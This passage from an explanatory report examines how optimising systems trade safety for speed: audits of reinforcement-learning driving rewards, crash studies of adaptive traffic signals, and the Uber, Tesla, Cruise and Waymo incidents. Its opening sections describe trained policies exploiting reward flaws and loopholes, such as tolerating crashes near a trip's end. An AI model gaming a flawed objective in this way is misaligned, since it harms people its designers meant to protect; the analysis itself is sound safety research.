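Liu and colleagues tested an existing method that penalises a system for moving away from the reference policy, and found that policies trained with it still entered situations the reference policy did not cover. The method uses a separate network to estimate how far behaviour has moved, and that network had too little training to do this well. More thorough training greatly reduced these excursions. In their traffic experiments, the proxy and the true reward gave the same weight to the gap between cars, which affects safety.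 The two rewards differed over speed and journey time, as they had in 2022.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated their training from three random starting points, and Liu and colleagues from five. Their results support the finding that these proxies lead to bad policies. Neither team varied network size in its main experiments, so they did not test the finding that larger networks fail suddenly. Both teams also used the same simulators as Pan and colleagues, so any quirk that makes blocking a ramp earn unusually high reward would affect all three sets of results.

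### Rewards that researchers wrote in good faith

Flaws built for an experiment may be worse than the ones designers make by accident. In 2021, Knox and colleagues audited rewards that researchers had designed to produce good driving, so any flaws in them were accidental. The audit covered 19 publications on self-driving cars trained by reinforcement learning, 10 of them in detail. Only one of those 10 described its reward and training task thoroughly, so Knox and colleagues wrote to the researchers to fill in the gaps.

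They checked the rewards for eight kinds of problem. Four are definite flaws: rewarding habits instead of outcomes, ranking a worse trip above a better one, tolerating too much risk, and leaving loopholes that trained cars exploit. The other four are warning signs: outcomes left out of the reward, outcomes counted twice, rewards tuned by trial and error, and incomplete published descriptions of the reward.

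Thirteen of the 19 publications rewarded driving habits, such as steering straight and overtaking. One reward function penalised a car for having its turn signal on. Methods exist for adding such incentives without changing which policy is best. Of the ten publications that Knox and colleagues studied in detail, eight rewarded habits, and none of the eight described using such a method. In one of them, the researchers had noticed a drawback of rewarding habits: their racing car took poor lines through bends, partly because it kept returning to the centre of the track.

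Under seven of the nine reward functions, crashing halfway through a trip scored higher than staying parked. Jianyu Chen and colleagues published one of these functions in 2019 for driving through a roundabout. Every tenth of a second, it awarded points equal to the car's speed in metres per second, up to a best speed of 5. It deducted 10 points for a collision, which a car at its best speed earned back in a fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues calculated a score of about 600 for the trip with the crash and −50 for staying parked.

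This does not mean that the car would try to crash, since crashing lowered its score. A completed trip scored 1,225, and a crash halfway lost the car about half of those points, nearly all of which it would have earned by driving the rest of the way. The car therefore had little incentive to avoid a crash near the end of a trip. By the same arithmetic, a car that crashed just before its destination would score about 1,214, less than 1 percent below a completed trip.

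### How to calculate an acceptable crash rate

Two functions did give the parked car a higher score than the crash. For those, Knox and colleagues calculated the break-even crash rate described earlier, which they call an indifference point. If a share p of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash, the indifference point is where

score of parking = p × score of success + (1 − p) × score of a crash.

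In their small example, a successful trip scores 10, staying parked scores −5 and a crash scores −10. If p is the probability that a trip succeeds, driving and parking score the same on average when −5 = 10p − 10(1 − p), which gives p = 0.25. Driving therefore scores better than parking as long as more than one trip in four succeeds, even with almost three crashes for every success. Suppose a full trip is 1 kilometre and crashes happen halfway. At the break-even rate, for each crash the car covers half a kilometre on the failed trip and a third of a kilometre on successful trips, so it crashes about once every 0.83 kilometres.

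One of the real functions came from a 2018 paper by David Isele and colleagues on crossing junctions where the car's view may be blocked. It gave 1 point for getting across and subtracted 10 for a collision and a small amount for each moment that passed. A successful crossing scored 0.8, a crash −10.1 and waiting until time ran out −1. At the indifference point, about five crossings succeed for every crash. Since the crossing is about 20 metres long, that is one crash every 110 metres.

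The strictest of the nine functions scored driving and parking equally at about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimated that a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 crashes about once every 2,000 kilometres. The seven functions that ranked the crash above parking never scored parking as the better choice, however high the crash rate.

The comparison with human drivers is rough. The figure for drunk teenagers is the crash rate of all drivers of that age multiplied by 37, and it counts only crashes recorded by police. A junction is also more dangerous per metre than most of a normal drive. But these problems would have to distort the result by a factor of thousands to bring even the strictest function up to the level of a drunk teenager.

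The audit covers only research prototypes, one of them for a racing game, and Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds and trip lengths where the publications did not give them. They also added up rewards without discounting, although nearly all the publications trained their systems with discounting, which gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. Discounting could change some of the rankings, but it would not necessarily favour caution. With a discount of 1 percent per step and ten steps a second, a crash 30 seconds ahead counts for only about 5 percent of its stated penalty.

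The same weaknesses were still common a few years later. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that many functions deducted a fixed amount for any collision, so a low-speed bump received the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Most functions added up separate scores for aims such as safety and progress. They object that this gives safety no priority over progress. The real balance, however, depends on how large each score is.

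They suggest making the penalty grow with the square of the car's speed, as one published function did. That function was the strictest in the audit by Knox and colleagues, but its more sensible formula did not by itself produce an acceptable crash rate. The 2024 review did not calculate indifference points for newer functions. The only method it found for validating rewards was the 2021 audit's checks, which Abouelazm and colleagues consider impractical to apply by hand to a task as complex as driving.

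Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the publications despite the poor rewards, and they suggest that trial and error explains why. All eight research groups that described their design process said they had trained a car, watched what it did and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. This removes the failures that the researchers happen to see, but it fits the reward to one learning method and one length of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then usually train for longer with the finished reward. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, a longer run or a larger network sometimes made an apparently adequate reward fail.

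## Have traffic systems that optimise flow made real roads more dangerous?

The simulated systems learned to sacrifice things their rewards undervalued, but none of the traffic rewards counted crashes. Engineers have been developing traffic lights that optimise flow since the 1970s, so the crash records of real junctions offer a more direct test. Most studies of those records find no clear change or fewer crashes. That counts against assuming that faster traffic leads directly to more injuries, as it did at the invented junction. A comparison of signal timings in Utah comes closer to the invented case.

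### How adaptive signals choose their timings

Conventional traffic lights usually follow plans that engineers prepare from traffic counts, with different plans for different times of day. These plans work badly when traffic differs from the counts, and they go out of date as a town grows. An adaptive system measures traffic continuously and adjusts the timings in response. It typically changes the cycle length (the time taken to serve every direction once), the split (each direction's share of the cycle) and the offset (the delay between green lights at neighbouring junctions).

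SCATS, a system developed in Sydney, counts vehicles at the stop line in each lane and adjusts the signal timings based on the previous cycles. InSync, a newer American system, uses a camera to monitor each junction and has no fixed cycle, so it can skip a direction where nobody is waiting or serve a busy one twice. It first schedules green periods that let groups of vehicles travel along the main road without stopping, then optimises each junction within that schedule.

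*Developing Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* (Avelar, Park and colleagues, 2021), a study for the US Federal Highway Administration, gives three examples of what adaptive traffic lights optimise for, none of which is fewer crashes: less delay, balanced queues, and queues short enough not to spill back. These lights are therefore a good place to check whether leaving crashes out of the objective is enough to cause serious harm.

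### How to estimate the crashes that would have happened anyway

Researchers usually report the effect of a road safety measure as a crash modification factor, which is the number of crashes with the measure in place divided by the number expected without it. If a group of junctions would have had 100 crashes under the old lights and has 83 under the new ones, the factor is 0.83. Researchers can't observe the 100, so a study's reliability depends on how well they estimate it.

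The crash count from the years before installation is a poor estimate of how many crashes a junction would have had without the new system. After an unusually bad run, a junction will probably have fewer crashes the next year even if its signals stay the same, an effect called regression to the mean. An empirical Bayes study corrects for this by combining each junction's own record with the records of similar junctions.

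The analyst starts with a formula that predicts crashes from the traffic on the two roads and from features such as turning lanes. The expected number of crashes in the period before installation is then

expected = w × predicted + (1 − w) × observed, where w = 1 / (1 + k × predicted).

The number k measures how much similar junctions differ. When they differ a lot, the prediction is less reliable, so w is small and the junction's own record counts for more. The analyst then scales the expected number of crashes for the length of the later period and any change in traffic. Finally, the analyst divides the total observed crashes at all the junctions by the total expected, with a small correction for uncertainty.

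Suppose a junction had 18 crashes in two years, the formula predicted 8, and k is 0.5. Then w is 0.2, and the expected number is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 18 = 16, or 8 a year. The city installs adaptive lights, traffic stays the same, and 8 crashes happen the next year. A simple comparison shows a fall from 9 a year to 8. The empirical Bayes comparison shows no effect, because 8 crashes were expected even without the new lights.

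This method accounts for unlucky years and changes in traffic volume, but not for other changes that might happen at the same time, such as safer cars or stricter policing. To account for those, researchers need similar junctions that kept their old lights. In the Federal Highway Administration study, researchers could put together a sound comparison group in only one of the three states. The effect of adaptive control depends on details such as the quality of the old timings, and researchers seldom have those details for enough junctions to match them.

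### What the crash records show

Virginia's transport department began installing InSync on 13 roads in 2011. *Evaluation of the Virginia Department of Transportation Adaptive Signal Control Technology Pilot* (Fontaine, Ma and Hu, 2015) analysed 47 junctions on ten of those roads, using crash records from the five years before installation and the one or two years after. *Crash modification factors for adaptive traffic signal control* (Tang, Gayah and Donnell, 2020) applied the empirical Bayes method to data from across Pennsylvania.

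*Safety Analysis and Crash Modification Factors of an Adaptive Signal Control Technology* (Osorio and Benekohal, 2019) compared crashes at six junctions on one road in Champaign, Illinois, from 2012 to 2014 with those in the 18 months from May 2015. *Safety Evaluation of an Adaptive Signal Control Technology* (Kodi, Kitali and colleagues, 2022) compared 42 junctions that had adaptive lights with 47 that did not.

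| Study | Junctions with adaptive lights | Factor for all crashes | Factor for injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fontaine and colleagues | 47 in Virginia | 0.83 (95% range about 0.73 to 0.93) | 0.92 (about 0.76 to 1.08) |
| Avelar and colleagues | 45 in Florida | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Avelar and colleagues | Texas | No clear change | No clear change |
| Avelar and colleagues | Virginia | 0.87 | 0.64, fatal and severe only |
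| Tang and colleagues | Pennsylvania | Slight rise, not significant | Fall, not significant |
| Osorio and Benekohal | 6 in Illinois | Close to 1 | 0.67, not significant |
| Kodi and colleagues | 42 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The first Virginia study found that all crashes fell by about 17 percent, too much to attribute to chance. Injury crashes may also have fallen, by about 8 percent, but the estimate is compatible with a small rise. Fontaine and colleagues therefore assumed that the lights had prevented only crashes that damaged property, a benefit they valued at about $11,340 per junction per year. Ma, Fontaine and colleagues (2015) reported on the same 47 junctions in *Estimation of the Safety Effects of an Adaptive Traffic Signal Control System* and concluded that adaptive control could reduce injury crashes too. The injury estimate is too uncertain to be more than weak support for this.

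The ratio of observed to expected crashes also varied among the ten Virginia roads, from 0.52 to 1.38, and was above 1 on four of them. Each road had only a few junctions, so chance may explain much of the spread, but a city could not assume that its own road would match the Virginia average.

Avelar and colleagues found a statistically significant rise in crashes in Florida with one method, but a more robust method did not confirm it, so they concluded that the data showed no change. In Texas they found 44 percent fewer rear-end crashes but no other clear effect. Their Virginia factor for all crashes is 0.87, slightly less favourable than the 0.83 that Fontaine and colleagues found. Their factor for fatal and severe crashes is 0.64, well below Fontaine and colleagues' 0.92, but the latter covers injury crashes of every severity. The two analyses may also share some junctions.

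Results from Pennsylvania conflict even more. Besides the study by Tang and colleagues, Osorio and Benekohal cite a 2018 analysis of 41 junctions by Khattak and colleagues, which found factors of 0.87 for all crashes and 0.64 for injury crashes. The Federal Highway Administration study cites a 2016 analysis by Khattak, also of 41 junctions and the same two adaptive systems, which found factors of 0.66 and 0.55. If these are the same junctions, as they appear to be, the estimated fall in all crashes shrank from 34 percent in 2016 to 13 percent in 2018, so the choice of statistical model can evidently affect the estimate as much as the lights do.

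Osorio and Benekohal describe their Illinois result as a decreasing trend in injury crashes, but six junctions are too few to tell a trend from chance. Fontaine and colleagues found the reverse pattern, with a clear fall in total crashes but not in injury crashes.

Kodi and colleagues' estimates of small reductions are surprisingly precise. A researcher using simple counting statistics would need about 2,200 injury crashes after installation to distinguish a 4 percent fall from chance. At the injury-crash rate of the Virginia junctions before InSync, 42 junctions would have that many in about 20 years. The result must depend on much busier junctions or on strong assumptions in the model.

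These studies make a large general rise in crashes unlikely. The rise at the invented junction was about 20 percent, and the 47 junctions in Virginia did better than that on average. A rise of a few percent, or a larger one on a particular road, would be much harder to rule out.

### Left turns in Park City

The clearest sign of a trade-off between flow and safety comes from Park City, Utah, where the state began installing SCATS, an adaptive traffic control system, in late 2005. In *Assessment of Surrogate Safety Benefits of an Adaptive Traffic Control System*, Stevanovic, Kergaye and Haigwood (2011) connected a copy of SCATS to a traffic simulator. They simulated the evening rush hour 50 times with SCATS and 50 times with conventional timing plans. Another program counted traffic conflicts, near misses that researchers use as a stand-in for crashes.

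SCATS reduced total simulated conflicts by 12 percent. Rear-end conflicts, which made up more than nine in ten of the total, fell by 13 percent. But conflicts between vehicles crossing each other's paths rose by 28 percent, from about 87 to 111 per run.

Stevanovic and colleagues traced both changes to the timings. SCATS could use cycles of up to 150 seconds, compared with 128 seconds under the old plans at the busiest junctions, and it gave most of the longer cycle to the main road. Fewer drivers had to stop, so there were fewer rear-end conflicts. SCATS also slightly shortened the time when drivers could turn left from side streets without oncoming traffic, so more of them had to turn through gaps in it.

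This resembles the invented junction, with side-street drivers in place of pedestrians. The increase in crossing conflicts is hard to see in the total, because SCATS added only 25 of them per run while removing about 1,500 rear-end conflicts. Side impacts generally injure people more badly than low-speed rear-end collisions, so counting every conflict equally would be the weighting error described earlier.

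The simulation alone would be limited evidence, because other researchers have found crossing conflicts to be the least reliable of the program's estimates, and simulated conflicts in Park City matched the locations of real crashes only weakly. But recorded crashes on the two main routes also rose, from about 90 a year before SCATS to about 110 after it. Angle crashes, the recorded type closest to a crossing conflict, rose from 29 a year to 49 and account for nearly all of the increase.

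Stevanovic and colleagues suspect that roadworks in 2007 and 2008 caused the rise, and do not blame SCATS. Utah also revised its crash report form in 2006, which may have changed how police classified some collisions. Because the study had no comparison roads, it cannot separate the effect of SCATS from that of the roadworks. Left turns from side streets are still worth checking wherever a city installs such a system, because the simulated conflicts agree with the recorded crashes.

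According to the Federal Highway Administration study, Fink and colleagues examined 498 junctions in Michigan and estimated in 2016 that SCATS reduces angle crashes by 19 percent. They also found more minor injuries and no significant fall in serious ones. They compared different junctions instead of following the same ones over time, so other differences between the junctions could have affected the result.

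The same federal study describes a 2014 analysis by Tageldin and colleagues of video from two junctions in Surrey, British Columbia. After the city installed adaptive lights, conflicts rose by between 16 and 69 percent, depending on the road, and became more severe. Journeys also took longer, so Surrey did not trade safety for speed.

### Why crashes might fall or stay level

A fall in crashes is usually explained by drivers stopping less often, which makes them less likely to be hit from behind. The fall in rear-end crashes in Texas fits this explanation, as does the 12 percent fall that Kodi and colleagues found. Virginia's records fit it less well, because rear-end crashes per junction fell by about 10 percent, before any correction for traffic, while angle crashes fell by about 27 percent.

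Drivers on the main road made fewer stops at 12 of the 13 Virginia sites, but crashes did not consistently fall most where stops fell most. Fontaine and colleagues suggest that drivers who rarely have to stop may pay less attention when they do, or that skipping and repeating green lights may cancel some of the benefit. Their test was weak, though, because they measured stops on only one day before installation and one day after.

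A second explanation is that adaptive systems usually don't change the timings that matter most for safety. The controller at the invented junction shortened the crossing and clearance times, whereas real systems mostly adjust cycle lengths, splits and offsets, within limits that engineers set in the local controller. Separate hardware also prevents conflicting green lights. So the system can take green time from a side street without sending cars into the junction before it has emptied.

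None of the crash studies tested this explanation directly. A test would need a comparison with systems that can shorten the protected timings, which a responsible city would be reluctant to install. The explanation does fit Park City, where the apparent harm came through left-turn time, which SCATS could change. If the explanation is right, adaptive lights have a good safety record partly because of the limits on how they pursue their objective, and that record might worsen if those limits were removed.

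Site selection could also make the results look too favourable. Virginia's engineers chose roads with variable traffic, heavy flows from side streets, conflicts with pedestrians and buses, or support from local authorities. They did not list a bad crash record among their criteria, so regression to the mean is a smaller worry than it would be in a safety programme. But they chose places where adaptive control might help, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

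The Virginia crash analysis also leaves out Braddock Road in Fairfax County, where the system did not run long enough to meet the study's requirement for crash data. Engineers removed it after seven months because delays grew on the main road, which was already over capacity, and apparently on the side streets too. Delays show up much sooner than a rise in injuries.

### Pedestrians and other streets

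The factors in the table do not separate pedestrians from people in vehicles, although the people hurt at the invented junction were pedestrians. Osorio and Benekohal did model pedestrian crashes, using a national formula based on traffic, pedestrian numbers and the number of lanes people have to cross. For a junction with 20,000 vehicles a day on the main road, 5,000 on the side road, 700 pedestrians and five lanes to cross, the formula predicts one pedestrian crash about every 15 years, or about every five years if there is a bus stop nearby.

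At those rates, six junctions would have one or two pedestrian crashes at most in 18 months. Even if adaptive lights doubled the danger to pedestrians, a study of that size would probably fail to detect the increase. A larger study could also miss it if it reported only total crashes, because collisions between vehicles are much more common.

Adaptive control could make crossing the road safer or more dangerous for pedestrians. The Federal Highway Administration study lists shorter signal cycles, and therefore shorter waits for pedestrians, among its possible benefits. But in Park City, SCATS allowed longer cycles at rush hour, and pedestrians who wait longer may be more tempted to cross against the light.

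Crash studies centred on junctions can also miss harm that moves elsewhere. Fontaine and colleagues counted crashes within 250 feet of a junction and left out the stretches between junctions. Daytime speeds on four of the main roads rose by an average of 5 miles per hour, and faster traffic could affect safety most on those stretches. They also excluded junctions without traffic counts for the minor road, typically shopping-centre entrances and other quiet turnings. Side-street delays often grew by 5 to 10 seconds per vehicle, which may lead some drivers to accept smaller gaps in traffic or find another route.

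Navigation apps can move traffic much further from the road it would otherwise use. In their experiment, Aya Kojima and colleagues inferred the danger that such detours add for pedestrians, but did not measure it. Measuring it would require crash counts for both the streets that gained traffic and the main roads that lost it, because a detour might make the main road safer. A 2025 study of AI enforcement cameras found that crashes had not moved elsewhere, but those cameras are meant to deter offences, while navigation software is meant to find faster routes.

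Transport departments can justify adaptive lights without knowing how they affect safety. Avelar and colleagues estimated that the benefits are about 25 times the costs even if the lights prevent no crashes, because drivers save so much time. If crashes fall by 13 percent, the ratio rises to about 66. Most agencies would go ahead at either ratio, so they have little financial reason to pay for a long study of injuries.

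Newer trials may have the same gap. Press reports on a 2026 trial of AI traffic lights in Moreton Bay, Australia, list traffic flow, idling and emissions as its measures of success. All three could improve while injuries rose. The council may also be monitoring crashes, but a short trial would reveal only a very large change in their number.

The safety record of older adaptive systems is also limited evidence about the safety of controllers that learn. SCATS and InSync follow procedures that engineers wrote, while a controller trained by reinforcement learning could arrive at timings that no engineer had considered. Its designers would have to decide which timings it may change before they had any crash records from it.

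## Have self-driving cars given up caution for smoother or faster travel?

After a serious crash involving a self-driving car, investigators can read the software's log and ask its designers why they built it that way, whereas crash counts at a junction seldom show why the traffic lights behaved as they did. The official files on Uber, Tesla and Cruise each describe a design that gave up some caution. The cases differ in who made that choice, who knew about it and how much it contributed to any harm.

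### Uber's one-second delay before braking

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates crashes but does not assign liability, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

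| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | about 44.7 | The classification switches between unknown object and vehicle, then becomes bicycle |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The software sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The software sees a bicycle fully in its path, too late to steer around, and a one-second delay begins |
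| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the wheel |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people crossed this way, because it trained its operators to watch for them.

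Uber's one-second delay, which it called action suppression, applied whenever avoiding a collision needed harder or more sudden braking than the software's limits allowed. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator also had a chance to take over, but got no alert when the delay began. Uber added the delay because false alarms could have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

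That reason was partly about safety as well as smoothness. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over the previous 18 months, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car. Needless hard braking could have added to the number of such collisions.

A second rule is harder to defend. If the situation was still dangerous after the delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, although braking harder would have made the impact slower and less likely to kill.

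Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the crash. By the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. If it had started braking at once, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39, because of its limit on how quickly the braking could build up. Under the higher limit that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. These are rough estimates that ignore the time the brakes take to respond. The car lost more time in the four seconds when its software had detected the woman but had not recognised the danger. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which recognised her 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid her.

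### The backups that Uber removed

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's design switched them off whenever its software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brakes could not prioritize one command over another when they conflicted.

Volvo simulated how the factory system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's commands take priority. It then left the factory system on, which suggests the technical conflict had been solvable.

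That left the operator, who had a television show streaming on her phone throughout the trip and spent about a third of her driving time looking down towards it. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and back up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

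It also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which it described as an operational decision that let it run more test cars. Supervisors rarely reviewed the video from the cameras facing the operators.

The engineers therefore knew they were trading some emergency braking for fewer false alarms, and they relied on the operator to make up for the lost braking. Managers then made the operator less dependable so that they could test more cars. The car's perception system failed first, but the braking rules and the staffing decision removed much of what could have limited the harm to the woman crossing the road, who had no say in these decisions.

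Uber gradually removed the delay after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms. By then it was testing improved software at no more than 25 mph, so this does not show that the older software could have done without the delay at 45 mph.

### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020, Tesla sent a group of owners an update that let their cars roll through all-way stops, junctions where every driver must stop. The cars ran Full Self-Driving (Beta), which could steer, accelerate and brake but needed a driver to supervise it. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for a rolling stop. The driver had to have enabled the function in a settings profile, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph with a good view of the junction. Every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the software had to detect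 no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition was not met, the car would stop completely.

The profile that allowed rolling stops was called Assertive, according to Motor Authority, and the others were Chill and Average. Tesla did not explain in its filing why it offered the function. The likely attraction is a quicker, smoother trip, which is also why many human drivers roll through stop signs.

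This is the clearest case of a deliberate trade. Tesla's engineers wrote the rule that let cars cross a junction without the full stop the law required, and drivers chose the profile that turned it on. The rule did not come from a learning system maximising a flawed reward. People crossing the junction had no say in whether the cars used it.

It is unclear how much danger the rolling stops added. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries connected with them, and Insurance Journal (2022) quoted Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying "there were no safety issues". A car moving at 5.6 mph can stop very quickly when it detects a pedestrian. But the condition about pedestrians protects only those the software detects, and a full stop gives the driver more time to notice anyone it has missed. The absence of known crashes is also weak evidence of safety, because the function was limited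 to early users who were supposed to be watching the road.

Tesla met twice with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in January 2022 and decided the day after the second meeting to disable rolling stops in a recall of 53,822 vehicles. A year later, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with its beta self-driving software. Fortune (2023) reported that the problems included incomplete stops, driving straight from turn-only lanes and not always following speed limits. Tesla had already disabled rolling stops, so the later incomplete stops apparently had another cause.

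### How Cruise's safety manoeuvre dragged a pedestrian

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries.

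Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the crash in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. He found the first sign of trouble several seconds before the collision, when the woman crossed the Cruise car's lane before reaching the Nissan's. During the 2.6 seconds she was in the Cruise car's lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived.

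That prediction was correct, but oncoming traffic then blocked her in the next lane. California law requires drivers to slow down or take other necessary care as they approach someone in a crosswalk. Koopman argues that by accelerating towards her, the car reduced the time it had to deal with a surprise. When she landed in its lane, the car could still have avoided her by braking immediately, but it braked too late and hit her at 18.6 mph.

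This acceleration is the part of the case that most resembles trading caution for faster travel, and it may not have been unusual. NHTSA identified two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks and two of crashes involving pedestrians, though four reports are not enough to establish how often the cars did this.

The dragging had a different cause. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that its cars were designed to follow a collision with a manoeuvre meant to reduce both safety risks and "other disruption". Sometimes the car stayed still, but often it pulled over out of traffic. The software chose based on details such as which part of the car had been hit and how severe the collision seemed.

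The Cruise robotaxi wrongly identified a side impact and began pulling over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reported that Exponent also found errors in the software's estimates of where the woman and the car were.

The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second before it set off again, reaching 7.7 mph. One of its wheels began to slip against the woman's legs. The software detected the slip and stopped the car, but did not recognise that the car had trapped a person. Otherwise, the manoeuvre might have continued for up to 100 feet.

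Engineers call the stable stop at the end of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the name does not guarantee that reaching it carries the least possible risk. Moving out of traffic makes it less likely that another car will hit the stopped one, and it also clears the road, so the same manoeuvre serves both safety and traffic flow. These two aims probably agree in most collisions, but they conflict when someone is under the car, because moving it endangers that person.

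A perception error led to the wrong manoeuvre, but the error was so harmful because the car moved without first checking with a person. Remote staff connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over, and one of them saw the pedestrian on its hood. If the car had paused for perhaps 10 seconds, they might have been able to keep it still.

If such a pause held up 20 vehicles, the lost time would be worth less than $2 at the federal value of about $33 per vehicle-hour. Alaska values a serious injury at $1.2 million, so the pause would justify its cost if it prevented one such injury in about 650,000 collisions. This estimate leaves out the danger of another driver hitting the stopped car, which is the best argument for moving at once.

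Koopman suggests that heavy criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic could have encouraged designers to make them move away quickly. If he is right, public pressure to fix a visible problem made a rarer danger worse. The recall report does not say how Cruise balanced traffic disruption against safety.

Cruise's engineers knew that the cars could pull over after a crash, but there is no evidence that they foresaw this result. Three weeks after the collision, Cruise finished a review of its driving data and simulations. It estimated that a similar failure with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said the updated software would have kept the car still on October 2.

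Cruise's management made the aftermath worse. The law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on October 3. In their first meetings with regulators, Cruise's representatives tried to play a full video but did not mention the dragging, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. The law firm did not find that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, but it interviewed only the company's employees and contractors. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

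### Waymo's school buses and stalled taxis

Waymo, a sister company of Google, has run a much larger driverless service than Cruise did. In September 2025, a witness in Atlanta filmed one of its cars driving around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. The school district in Austin, Texas, later reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses at least 19 times that school year, including five times after Waymo had updated the software to prevent this. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 and said the incidents had caused no injuries.

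Waymo treated the problem as a software error, not as a decision to save time at school buses. But the car in Atlanta stopped before going around the bus, so it had not simply failed to see an obstacle. One plausible but unconfirmed explanation is that the car followed a rule for passing stopped vehicles such as delivery vans. Without such a rule, a car would wait indefinitely behind every stopped vehicle and block the road, but the same rule could be dangerous beside a school bus.

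The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that Waymo had made its cars drive more assertively, partly because very passive cars disrupted traffic. The timing does not show that this change caused the school bus incidents.

Too much caution caused trouble that December, when a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions, blocking traffic. Waymo explained that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and that these requests had piled up. It said it would update the software so that cars crossed more decisively during power cuts. The change may well be sensible, but it reflects the kind of pressure that Koopman suspected at Cruise.

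In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and the child's injuries were minor. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been careful enough near a school at drop-off time. A careful driver might have been going more slowly before the child appeared, so the car's quick braking doesn't show that it was careful enough.

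### How Waymo's crash rate compares with that of human drivers

These cases are weak evidence of how often driverless cars crash overall. A peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, covered Waymo's driverless trips in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. Compared with estimates for human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death.

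The researchers worked for Waymo, so independent checks are desirable, although federal rules require companies to report such crashes publicly. People do not report every crash to the police, so the comparison for minor injuries depends partly on an estimate of how many go unreported. The human figures also include drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be a tougher standard. The average driver is still the right comparison if driverless taxis replace average drivers.

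The result for serious injuries is based on a handful of Waymo crashes, so the true reduction could be considerably smaller or larger than 85 percent. 56.7 million miles is too short a distance to conclude much about deaths. The US has recently had a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one over that distance.

None of these objections seems large enough to explain the whole difference in injuries. On this evidence, Waymo's cars were probably much safer than the average human driver on the streets where they operated. The findings apply to the software of that period and do not establish the safety of other companies' cars or of Waymo's later, more assertive driving.

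### How a safer car can still make a bad trade

A self-driving fleet can have a low crash rate and still follow a dangerous rule, because the rule may matter only in rare situations. Cruise estimated that its pull-over failure would occur between about 0.6 and 6 times in 56.7 million miles, so a company could have the same defect and still report far fewer injuries than human drivers. Cruise says it drove more than 5 million miles before October 2023 without injuring a pedestrian. At the estimated failure rate, most fleets would not encounter the problem over that distance.

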